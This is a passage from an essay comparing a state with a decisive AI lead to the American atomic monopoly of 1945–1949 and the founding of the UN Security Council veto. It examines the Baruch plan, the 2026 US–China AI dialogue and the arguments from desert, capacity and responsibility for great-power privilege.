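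Rivals are unlikely to wait to see whether an AI leader can neutralize their weapons. In May 2026, days after a summit between Trump and Xi, Beijing and Moscow criticized Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, for its "serious negative consequences for international security", the journalist Amber Wang reported in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. Golden Dome has not yet been proven against a large attack. A visible attempt to make Chinese and Russian weapons useless through AI would presumably alarm both governments more, while they could still respond.

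Nuclear weapons deter invasion and attack, but they do not stop a rival from growing ten times richer or from making the rest of the world depend on its AI. A threat to start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe. An AI leader could come to dominate most countries without ever attacking a nuclear power. States without nuclear weapons, which are nearly all states, would have the least protection.

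In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence as a remedy. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, starting with espionage and covert interference in training runs and rising to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already roughly describes the world. They recommend that states keep it stable by making clear what they would attack and by placing data centres away from cities.

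If this works, states would check each other, because one that was behind could still prevent a rival from gaining a decisive lead. But governments may not be able to tell when a rival is close to one, as Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). They could then act too late, or attack a rival that isn't close. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because a nuclear power can wait, knowing its retaliation would be just as terrible after an attack, while a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds. Every government therefore has a reason to move early. A country that cannot mount such an attack would gain only whatever benefit comes from the leaders' fear of each other.

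### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow agreed in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the US and Chinese governments treated each other as the two AI powers that mattered, but they committed themselves to very little. After Xi's state visit in September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. He reads the pact as an American admission that China is a serious competitor.

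The American officials involved said that the dialogue would not bind them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether the two sides had held a session by the end of the month.

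Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how it would work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails, the two of us", without giving details.

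Trump told reporters that the United States was leading and China was second, and that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing quoted in the same article, thought that Washington wanted the two countries to manage the risks together while it kept its technological advantage. If he is right, the Americans want a partner that helps with safety but cannot block them. That would put China in something like Britain's position in 1945, which Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept.

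Later the same day Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first meeting ever held between the leaders of the three countries. Some of the press called it "Yalta 2.0". The three leaders did produce a text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which has four points:

- As permanent members of the Security Council, the three countries committed themselves to reforming the UN.
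- They plan to increase supplies of refined petroleum products.
- They warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction.
- They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

The declaration does not mention AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026), Trump presented it as a formal agreement that nuclear conflict must never happen. But the leaders of all five permanent members had already issued the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026, and the declaration did not replace it. An analyst interviewed in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) said China also avoided any commitment to three-way arms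 negotiations.

The comparison with Yalta is limited. The leaders at Yalta settled the voting formula that became part of the Charter while their armies were still fighting a war they had nearly won. O'Neill (2026), in *Trump Got His Yalta Photograph, But Little Else*, saw little in present conditions to suggest that the three men who met in Shenzhen were about to reshape the international order. The columnist Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), called the meeting "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling".

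The choice of participants is more informative than the text. Russia took part because of its nuclear weapons and its war in Ukraine, and was not involved in what Trump and Xi said about AI. The United States, China and Russia cannot amend the UN Charter without Britain and France, which also have permanent seats on the Security Council but were absent. The equal vetoes of 1945 therefore still restrain stronger states in this one respect, although the balance of power that produced them is long gone. An AI agreement between the United States and China would not need British or French consent.

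According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), Putin appealed to the three countries' past as "victors in World War II" and their joint responsibility for peace, while smaller countries feared that the leaders wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, had objected beforehand that a meeting of these three would encourage Putin to continue his war, while one between Ukraine, the United States and Russia could help end it (The Kyiv Independent's *Trump joins Putin, Xi in signing 'declaration of peace'*). Ukraine did not get a seat at the meeting, even though Washington and Moscow can still check each other.

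## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. The monopoly began in the months when governments were founding the UN, and a year later the Americans tried to set up another international body to control the bomb. A state with a wide lead in AI would be more like the United States in those years than like the five permanent members of the Security Council together. The American monopoly is therefore the best historical evidence of what such a lead would and would not allow a state to do.

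### What the founders knew

Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb when Roosevelt died and he became president on 12 April 1945. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, mentioned it to him that day. On 24 April, in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), Stimson asked for a longer talk because the subject had "such a bearing on our present foreign relations". He and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, briefed Truman fully on 25 April, the day the San Francisco conference opened. According to the History Channel's *Truman is briefed on Manhattan Project*, they told him that the Soviet Union might have atomic weapons within four years.

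Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that if the United States kept its atomic lead, it would be much safer and world peace would be much more likely. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, thought it "practically certain" that the country could not stay ahead indefinitely. He expected scientists to find cheaper methods, so that smaller nations or even groups might one day build a bomb in secret. He thought that controlling the weapon would require rights of inspection inside other countries that nobody had yet contemplated, and that it was unrealistic to plan a world peace organisation without taking the weapon into account. Responsible Statecraft's *A tragic illusion* (2020) reports that Stimson advised Truman to postpone the San Francisco conference, but he gave no such advice in this memorandum.

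John Foster Dulles, an adviser to the American delegation in 1945, later told the American Bar Association as Secretary of State that none of the delegates had known about the bomb (Dulles 1953, *U. S. Constitution and U. N. Charter, appraisal*). "The Charter is thus a pre-atomic-age charter," he said, and in that sense it was obsolete before it came into force. He thought that if the delegates had known, they would have made its provisions on disarmament "far more emphatic and realistic".

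Dulles was right about the drafting. The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. Most delegates probably knew nothing about the bomb, but Dulles exaggerated in saying that nobody knew. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers all attended, and they were aware of atomic work in their own countries or others. The Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had supervised his country's atomic project and had reports from spies inside the American one.

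But signing the Charter did not bind a state until it ratified, and United Nations records show that all five permanent members completed ratification after Hiroshima.

| Permanent member | Date of ratification, 1945 | Days after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 August | 2 |
| France | 31 August | 25 |
| China | 28 September | 53 |
| United Kingdom | 20 October | 75 |
| Soviet Union | 24 October | 79 |

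The American ratification date is a little misleading, because the Senate had approved the Charter on 28 July, by 89 votes to 2, when few senators had heard of the bomb. Truman knew of it throughout. The other four governments had weeks after Hiroshima to reconsider. The Soviet Union had most to fear from an American monopoly but joined anyway, and Stalin presumably valued a veto in the Security Council more after the bombing.

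These governments could only accept or reject the text, so ratification does not prove that they thought it adequate for the atomic age. Two weeks before the Charter came into force, Senator William Fulbright, the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and Albert Einstein called the Charter "a tragic illusion" in a letter to the *New York Times*, because it left rival states fully sovereign. The ratifications show that the five preferred this Charter to none, even when they knew that only one of them had the bomb.

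Dulles's guess about what delegates who knew about the bomb would have written is harder to check, but something close to a test came within a year. The General Assembly's first resolution, on 24 January 1946, set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission made up of the members of the Security Council and Canada. Its negotiators knew about the bomb and still could not agree on how to disarm. The wartime allies might have found agreement easier in the spring of 1945, before they had fallen out over so much else. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold a conference to review the Charter, but it set no date.

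### The American offer of 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 was the first detailed American plan for international control of atomic energy. It was named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, but many of its ideas came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report started from the problem that a plant that makes nuclear fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess the intentions of whoever was running it.

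The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium and operate every dangerous plant. Any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not need to guess at its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs and time to respond.

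Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a revised version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. The main change concerned punishment. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed fixing penalties in the treaty in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and suspending the Security Council veto in such cases: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Baruch wanted a fast response because he estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing but perhaps only twelve months if it seized a working plant.

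He also proposed giving the Authority the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, arguing that it had to know more than anyone else to recognise misuse. The United States would have handed its technical lead to an international body, a remarkable offer for a country with a monopoly.

The order of events was less generous:

1. Governments would agree on a treaty and on the stages by which it would take effect.
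2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
3. It would take over the dangerous plants and license and inspect the rest.
4. When the system was working and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over what it knew about producing atomic energy.

The plan would have let the Americans keep building bombs until its last stage, and they kept building them during the talks. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee ran at full capacity throughout, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, which still operates there. The US Navy exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech.

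### The Soviet objection

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and within three months of the treaty taking effect they would destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had. Talks on inspection could follow.

Each side proposed the arrangement that left it less exposed. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet officials would have let foreigners survey their uranium deposits and run their plants while the Americans still had bombs. If the plan had then broken down, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and the United States would have lost almost nothing. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without any way to check whether anyone else was building them. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* concludes that neither side made any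 concessions in the six months after Baruch's speech.

By December Gromyko accepted that the inspectors could take their daily decisions by majority vote, with no veto, but he would not give up the veto over punishments. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent on the day of the final debate, lists his complaints that the control system was not clearly part of the Security Council's system, that limiting the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first.

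The fight over the veto was arguably unnecessary, as Acheson thought at the time. If a great power broke the treaty and started to build bombs, the others could only stop it by threatening war, and no voting rule would make that easier or harder. Removing the veto on penalties made Baruch's plan look tough and gave Gromyko a good legal reason to refuse it. But Stalin might have refused any version. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the period, shows that he and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

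Dmitry Manuilsky, speaking for the Ukrainian Soviet republic in 1948, made the Soviet case with a memorable analogy. He asked the Security Council to imagine that Chicago wanted to stop the slaughter of cattle. The butchers agree, but insist that before anyone discusses a ban, the city must control the ore for their knives and then the workers who make them. It is an effective analogy, but it leaves out the difficulty that Acheson and Lilienthal had started with. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could see what was going on in a closed Soviet city the way anyone can see whether a slaughterhouse is working.

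### Two votes, one veto

On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for the plan, in a report that included Baruch's demand on the veto. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Australian cable and the press agree on these numbers. Kihss (1946), in *1946*, a dispatch for the *New York Herald Tribune*, lists the ten as the four permanent members other than the Soviet Union, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. Ten days earlier the commission had approved the plan in principle, also by ten votes to none, after Gromyko withdrew from the discussion (The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946)).

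The vote on 30 December had no legal effect, because the commission had only adopted a report recommending a treaty. In their timeline, van der Merwe and Hadshar attribute the plan's failure that day to a Soviet veto, but the veto exists only in the Security Council, and the Soviet delegate had not voted no.

Eighteen months later, on 22 June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the commission's reports. Nine members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1948). Canada then proposed merely to send the reports to the General Assembly. Gromyko insisted that this was also a matter of substance but did not press the point, and the reports went to the Assembly. In November the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6.

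The United States had the only atomic bombs, a majority in every UN body that considered the plan, and the support of most governments. It still could not found the order it wanted, because the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most, had refused. In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued, as few officials would in public, that the West should press the Soviet Union to join an international authority and be ready to threaten war if it would not. The American government never made that threat.

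### Why the monopoly did not give control

One reason was that the United States had very few bombs. The historian David Rosenberg published the declassified figures for 1945 to 1948 in 1982, and the 1949 figure comes from a later official count.

| Date | Atomic bombs in the American stockpile |
|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 |
| Mid-1946 | 9 |
| Mid-1947 | 13 |
| Mid-1948 | 50 |
| Mid-1949 | 170 |

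Some estimates are higher, at 110 bombs for 1948 and 235 for 1949, partly because they count at the end of the year. The air force could not have used all of these bombs at short notice. Crews stored the early bombs in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed about two days to put one together. In early 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry one, and they would have needed bases in Britain or elsewhere abroad to reach most Soviet targets.

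The Soviet army was the other obstacle. It had nearly three million men in 1948, about twice the American total, and many of them were in central Europe. Western planners expected to lose most of the continent in the first months of a war. They probably overrated the Soviet divisions, many of which were well below full strength, but Stalin benefited from the belief because it made an invasion of Western Europe a credible response to an atomic attack on Soviet cities.

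In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon studied what would happen if the United States dropped 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop Soviet troops from advancing into western Europe.

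American leaders also found it hard to turn the bomb into bargaining power. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had hoped it would make the Soviet government easier to deal with, but at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945 Molotov joked about it and conceded nothing. That month Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, gave up the idea of using the bomb to make the Soviet Union a freer country and favoured a direct approach to Moscow instead. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads and railways into the western sectors of Berlin. The Americans and British supplied those sectors by air, without threatening an atomic attack or sending an armed convoy, until Stalin lifted the blockade almost a year later.

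Truman's own reluctance also mattered. During the Berlin blockade he refused to transfer the bombs from civilian to military control, telling his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. It is hard to know how much weight to give his restraint, since the small stockpile and the threat from the Soviet army were also reasons not to use the bomb. His restraint would have been better tested if he had had a thousand bombs and Western Europe had not been exposed to Soviet attack.

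The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a few months later than the four-year estimate Truman had heard in 1945. By then the CIA had come to think mid-1953 was the most likely date. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the American project, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Britain, which had helped to build the American bomb, also started its own project after Congress cut off the exchange of atomic information in 1946.

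### Which limits would hold for an AI leader

The shortage of bombs has only a weak counterpart in AI. Each bomb took months of uranium or plutonium production, but anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them in minutes. Computing power limits how many copies can run at once, and a developer that has just finished a very large training run already controls a great deal of it. An AI leader would therefore probably not go through a period like 1945 to 1947, when the American monopoly rested mostly on reputation.

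Delivery would limit an AI leader in some fields more than others. The leader could immediately reach anything connected to a network, but it would need soldiers or machines to seize territory, guard a mine or stop a truck, and it would have to build the machines first. The Harmon committee's finding illustrates this, since even enormous destruction at a distance would not have given the Americans control on the ground.

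Russia and China can now strike American cities, whereas Stalin could only threaten America's allies in Europe. Unless AI overcame nuclear deterrence, an AI leader would face more dangerous opponents than the United States did in 1946.

Political restraint looks like the least reliable limit. Truman disliked the bomb because using it meant killing large numbers of civilians. In Forethought's scenario, a leader disarms its rivals without bloodshed, and a president who could do that might be much less reluctant. Truman also had to work through generals, aircrews, civilian custodians and Congress, any of whom could have objected. If AI systems did more of that work, fewer people would be able to refuse.

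The most important question is how long the lead lasts, and the evidence is mixed. AI leads have so far lasted months, whereas the atomic monopoly lasted four years. Theft would also be easier, because a spy would need to copy a file instead of memorising the design of a bomb, though the thief would still need the chips to run it. But AI may speed up AI research, whereas American bombs did not help physicists design better ones, and a rival in the Soviet position might then never catch up. In that case, the atomic monopoly would be a poor guide, because the Soviet Union always had good reason to expect that it could wait the monopoly out.

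A leader that tried to share its technology would also face the problem of who acts first, which defeated Baruch. It might promise to hand over its most capable models once inspectors were working in every country, but its rivals would worry that it might change its mind halfway. They would have less assurance than the Soviet Union had in 1946, because a government can destroy a bomb in front of witnesses but cannot easily prove that it has kept no copy of a file. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this problem by having the United States and China stop at the same time. That is fair if the two countries are nearly level. If one were several years ahead, a halt would preserve its lead, and the other would have much the same complaint that Manuilsky made about the Americans in 1948.

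## Privilege earned in a war and privilege gained by technology

The United States got its atomic monopoly by building the bomb first, and the Soviet government saw no reason why that should entitle the Americans to anything. The permanent Security Council seats of 1945 seem different, because the five states that received them had been on the winning side of a war. An AI leader would not have won a war on anyone's behalf. How much this weakens the comparison depends on whether the war justified the seats.

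### Desert, capacity and special responsibility

People give three reasons why some states should have rights that others lack. Under an argument from *desert*, the right is a reward for past sacrifice. Under an argument from *capacity*, these states have the right because only they can do a job that everyone needs done, such as enforcing peace. Under an argument from *special responsibility*, a state that must bear the burden of carrying out a decision may refuse to be outvoted on it.

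On a damaged ship, one passenger burned her hands putting out a fire, another is the only person aboard who can navigate, and a few strong ones would have to row the lifeboat. The burned passenger deserves thanks and care, but her sacrifice is no reason to let her steer. The navigator should steer even if he did nothing to fight the fire. The rowers have some claim to a say in whether the lifeboat goes out in a storm, but not in who gets which cabin.

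If a state deserves a privilege for what it did, its claim does not fade with time, and a weak state can deserve as much as a strong one. Capacity supports a privilege only while the state has that capacity and others lack it. Special responsibility supports a privilege only as far as the state has a matching duty, so a state with no duty to send troops cannot use its special responsibility to stop others from sending theirs.

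Bargaining power explains many privileges without justifying them. American drafts had included a great-power veto since 1943 and Congress wanted one, so the veto was not simply a concession to the Soviets. But according to *What's the context* (2015), a post on the British government's history blog, it was part of what Roosevelt gave in exchange for Soviet help against Japan, along with some Japanese-held islands and UN membership for two Soviet republics. To the extent that this is true, the veto was granted for future help, and none of the three grounds supports it.

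### Losses and effort in the war

The figures below are rounded, and those for China and for the Indian famine are especially uncertain.

| State | Permanent seat | War dead | Share of pre-war population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | yes | 27 million | 14% |
| China | yes | 14–20 million | 3–4% |
| France | yes | 600,000 | 1.4% |
| Britain | yes | 450,000 | 0.9% |
| United States | yes | 420,000 | 0.3% |
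| Poland | no | 6 million | 17% |
| India | no | 87,000 soldiers, and up to 3 million in the Bengal famine | under 1% |
| Canada | no | 45,000 | 0.4% |
| Brazil | no | 2,000 | under 0.01% |

Wartime losses did not determine which countries got permanent seats on the Security Council. Poland suffered greater losses than France, Britain or the United States, but it got no permanent seat and did not attend the San Francisco conference. Atkinson reported from the opening that nobody disputed Poland's membership, only who should represent it.

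Losses are a poor measure of what a country deserves, though, because most of the dead never chose to give anything up. About half of the Polish dead were Jews whom the Germans murdered. Effort is a better measure, and it makes three of the seats easy to defend. Soviet forces inflicted most of Germany's military losses, the United States armed its allies while fighting on two oceans, and Britain fought from the first week of the war in Europe to the last day of the war in Asia.

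It is much harder to say who should come next. China had fought Japan since 1937. India raised about 2.5 million volunteers. Canada put about 1.1 million of its 11 million people in uniform and in 1942 gave Britain a billion Canadian dollars. France lost its main campaign in six weeks in 1940, and its government then collaborated with Germany, although Free French forces and the resistance kept fighting. Judged by effort, Canada and India have at least as good a claim to a seat as France. India had no independent government, so its seat would in practice have been a second British one, but that objection is about control rather than India's war effort.

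The idea that countries earned their permanent seats in the war also fits badly with what happened to the seats later. Belarus lost about a quarter of its people in the war and Ukraine lost millions, but Russia alone took over the Soviet seat. In 1971, the government that had led China through the war lost its seat to the government that had driven it from the mainland.

### Why France and China got seats and Brazil did not

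Roosevelt wanted "Four Policemen" (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) to keep order, each mainly in its own part of the world. Britain doubted that China was a great power, and Churchill expected China to vote with the Americans. Stalin reluctantly accepted China because the United States insisted, and France because Britain did.

Stalin objected to France partly because he thought it had not earned equal rights in the war. When he met Roosevelt privately on 4 February 1945, Roosevelt belittled the French leader Charles de Gaulle, according to the FDR Library's *FDR at Yalta*. In the American minutes, Stalin complained that France had done little fighting but that de Gaulle demanded the same rights as the countries that had borne the burden. France still got its seat, because the great powers had already agreed at Dumbarton Oaks that it would have one "in due course".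 Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation there and became Secretary of State that winter, told his superior of the agreement in September 1944 in *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations*.

The same memorandum records the end of a plan to give Brazil a sixth permanent seat. The Brazilian diplomat and historian Garcia (2011) traces the episode in American, British and Brazilian records in *De como o Brasil quase se tornou membro permanente*. Roosevelt liked the idea. Brazil had declared war in 1942, let the Americans use its air bases and sent about 25,000 soldiers to Italy. But his own delegation unanimously advised against it. The delegates said that Brazil was not a great power, and that its doubtful military strength could undermine the main justification for the privileges, that the victorious powers would have greater responsibilities in the peace. They also pointed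 out that a sixth permanent seat would require more elected seats to keep the elected members in the majority, which would bring the total to thirteen, a number Roosevelt would reject as unlucky.

Roosevelt was not persuaded at first by the criticisms of a permanent seat for Brazil, most of which, as Garcia notes, applied equally to China and to de Gaulle's France. He gave way because the British and Soviet governments also opposed the seat. The British government feared having to explain to Canada and Australia, which had also made sacrifices, why Brazil should have a seat when they did not. Stettinius suggested a clause allowing for more permanent seats in future, but Alexander Cadogan, the British delegate, answered that states could always amend the Charter. No state has gained a permanent seat by amendment since.

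In December 1944 Stettinius explained the refusal to the American embassy in Rio de Janeiro, writing that a main factor in choosing the five permanent members was how much each could contribute to enforcing peace anywhere in the world, including the Far East. The Brazilian president, Getúlio Vargas, based his country's claim on what it had already done. On 8 May 1945, as Brazilians celebrated victory in Europe, he cabled his delegation in San Francisco that Brazil's cooperation and sacrifice made a permanent seat a just reward. Six days later the delegation withdrew its proposal for a Latin American seat rather than lose a vote on it.

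Most of Vargas's advisers had opposed Brazil's claim to a permanent seat in October, partly because a seat would bring heavy financial, political and military duties that Brazil did not want. They were using the argument from special responsibility against their own country's claim. The five permanent seats were not all granted for the same reason. Capacity accounts for the Soviet and American seats and, on a generous reading, the British one, but China and France also needed a powerful sponsor.

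### The rule for invitations

The founders applied a test connected with the war to every state they invited to San Francisco, but it was easy to pass. A state qualified if it was already one of the United Nations on 8 February 1945, or if it was one of nine other friendly states and declared war by 1 March. The nine were Turkey and eight "Associated Nations", most of them in Latin America.

According to the Soviet minutes of the Yalta session that discussed this, on the Marxists Internet Archive, Stalin again appealed to what countries deserved, saying that those that had really fought would resent sitting next to those that had "wavered and cheated". Roosevelt admitted that several South American republics had stayed out on Washington's advice, which he now called a mistake. Churchill said that Egypt had been more useful to Britain as a neutral, and he asked whether the Turks should not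 have a chance "to repent on their deathbed". He also made the practical argument that another group of declarations of war would unnerve Germany.

Turkey declared war on 23 February and never fought. Iceland had let American troops use its territory while the United States was still neutral, and both Roosevelt and Churchill wanted to invite it, but it would not declare war and so missed the conference. Countries qualified by declaring war, regardless of the help they had already given. That rule makes sense as a way to recruit members, but little sense as a way to honour sacrifice.

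Churchill appealed to sacrifice when he argued that two Soviet republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia, should become ordinary UN members with one vote each in the Assembly. He thought it illogical to make them wait while small countries that had done almost nothing were invited, and he spoke of their "martyrdom and sufferings", in the version given in Literary Hub's *Days Five and Six at Yalta* (2020).

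The three leaders did reward sacrifice at Yalta, but with goods and money. The Department of State's *Protocol of Proceedings at the Yalta Conference* (1945) gave priority for German reparations to the countries that had borne the main burden of the war, "suffered the heaviest losses" and organised the victory. The Soviet Union and the United States proposed a total of 20 billion dollars as a starting point, half of it for the Soviet Union, while the British refused to name a figure. The founders were therefore able to write a rule based on what countries had earned, but they wrote none like it for the Security Council.

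### The sponsors' statement of 7 June 1945

In a committee debate that began on 17 May 1945, New Zealand's delegates said that the Yalta formula for the veto was far from clear and asked the four sponsors to state exactly which decisions it covered. Only the British tried to answer, and Cadogan gave no more than a personal opinion, according to *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a report to Australia's acting prime minister. The sponsors eventually replied in a joint statement dated 7 June, which is the clearest defence of the veto.

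The statement has ten numbered paragraphs and an answer to a question about procedure. Newspapers printed it within days, including one in New Zealand that used the Official News Service's *Voting Procedure*. It does not mention the war, the dead or the victory. The closest reference is the phrase "in the present condition of the world". Its main argument, in the ninth paragraph, is that the great powers have a special responsibility, described as "primary responsibilities" for peace, and so nobody could expect them to act on decisions they had opposed.

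The sponsoring governments claimed that the veto should cover not only the use of force but also decisions to investigate a dispute or recommend a settlement, because these could start a "chain of events" that ended in force. A permanent member could have accepted an investigation and still vetoed the use of force, but the sponsors argued that the Council might then have to abandon a course it had begun, and so fail in its duty. This argument has some weight when troops are likely to be needed, but very little when a permanent member is shielding a friendly state from an inquiry.

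The statement assumes that these five have the primary responsibilities. The reason must be their capacity, which was doubtful for China and France. According to a New Zealand summary of the American view, held by the National Library of New Zealand, the responsible powers bear this duty "as trustees for all". A trustee who fails can normally be removed, but the Charter has no procedure for taking away a permanent seat.

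The burden also turned out smaller than the founders expected. In 1945, governments thought the UN would command a substantial force of its own, directed by a committee of the five powers' military chiefs. That committee had effectively stopped functioning by 1948, as van der Merwe and Hadshar recount. The veto had been a safeguard for states that expected to send soldiers on the Council's orders, and the five powers kept it even though they no longer faced that duty.

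### The same defence for an AI leader

An AI leader could adapt the ninth paragraph with few changes. Suppose that one state has the only systems able to find and shut down dangerous AI spreading through computer networks. Other states want it to act in their territory, or to act in a way that it thinks is reckless. It could reply that it cannot accept an obligation to run the defence according to decisions it opposed, and this argument would not depend on having fought a war. Since the official case for the veto was of this kind, the lack of a shared war weakens the analogy much less than it first appears to.

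The argument from capacity is harder to defend when it claims that only the leaders can protect others. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had shown what they could do by the spring of 1945, when their armies were in Germany. An AI leader's ability to protect others might be a forecast based mostly on its own tests. If rivals could offer the same protection a few months later, the leader would lose its claim to be indispensable at about the time governments finished drafting a treaty. Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-like body already includes states such as the Netherlands and South Korea because they are essential to the supply of chips, which is a kind of capacity that lies outside the leading laboratories.

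A second difficulty is that the AI leader may be a source of the danger it offers to control. This was partly true in 1945 too. The Soviet Union had invaded Poland and Finland in 1939, and the League had expelled it over Finland. But the danger the wartime alliance had fought came from Germany and Japan. A government might reasonably accept an AI leader's protection and still think it would have needed less protection if the leader had gone more slowly.

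Even a sound argument from special responsibility would give the leader less than the permanent members got. It would entitle the leader to refuse to run its own systems for a purpose it opposed, but not to stop other states from inspecting a data centre or regulating AI at home. The right would also lapse if the leader stopped doing the work that justified it. The Charter has no explicit condition of this kind, but a treaty could include one.

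### What an AI leader has given up

Some people will still feel that an AI leader deserves a special place for what it achieved. That argument works only if the leader made a sacrifice of its own and others benefited from it. Even then, someone would have to show that the leader deserves authority and not just some other reward.

Investors in AI companies bear the most obvious cost, because they put up very large sums and could lose them. But they invest for a share of the profits, which they receive if the company succeeds. Under Lend-Lease, by contrast, the United States shipped most of the goods without expecting payment, though it did expect the aid to help defeat its own enemies. A company that sold AI at a loss to poor countries for years would be closer to Lend-Lease than one that raised money to beat its competitors.

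Much of the groundwork for today's AI was publicly funded. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets government money, supported Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks from 2004, when few companies were interested. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built the image-recognition system that convinced much of the field that neural networks worked. They trained it on pictures that university researchers had collected and paid online workers to label. Companies also contributed a great deal. Google staff, for example, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But a division of credit would have to include taxpayers in several countries. Canada, as in 1945, would have a decent claim to a seat but would not get one.

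The companies also used other people's writing. In 2020, about three-fifths of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from a non-profit's copy of the public web, whose millions of authors had no say. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement was for the pirated copies.

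Writers do not earn privilege just because AI was trained on their work. Most of them wrote for their own reasons and lost nothing when a company copied their pages. A novelist or illustrator whose customers now use AI instead has lost something, but did not choose to give it up. Still, because AI systems were built using other people's work, an AI leader could not claim to have produced them alone.

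If Scher and colleagues are right that superintelligence could cause human extinction, the race to build it also endangers everyone alive, and hardly any of them agreed to it. The people who died for the Soviet Union's victory were mainly its own. A laboratory that risks everyone's lives has a weaker claim to a reward, even if the gamble succeeds, just as a driver who speeds through a town and hits nobody has earned nothing from the pedestrians. The laboratory might answer that someone less careful would otherwise have built it first. That could excuse the risk if it were true, but every competitor can say the same about the others.

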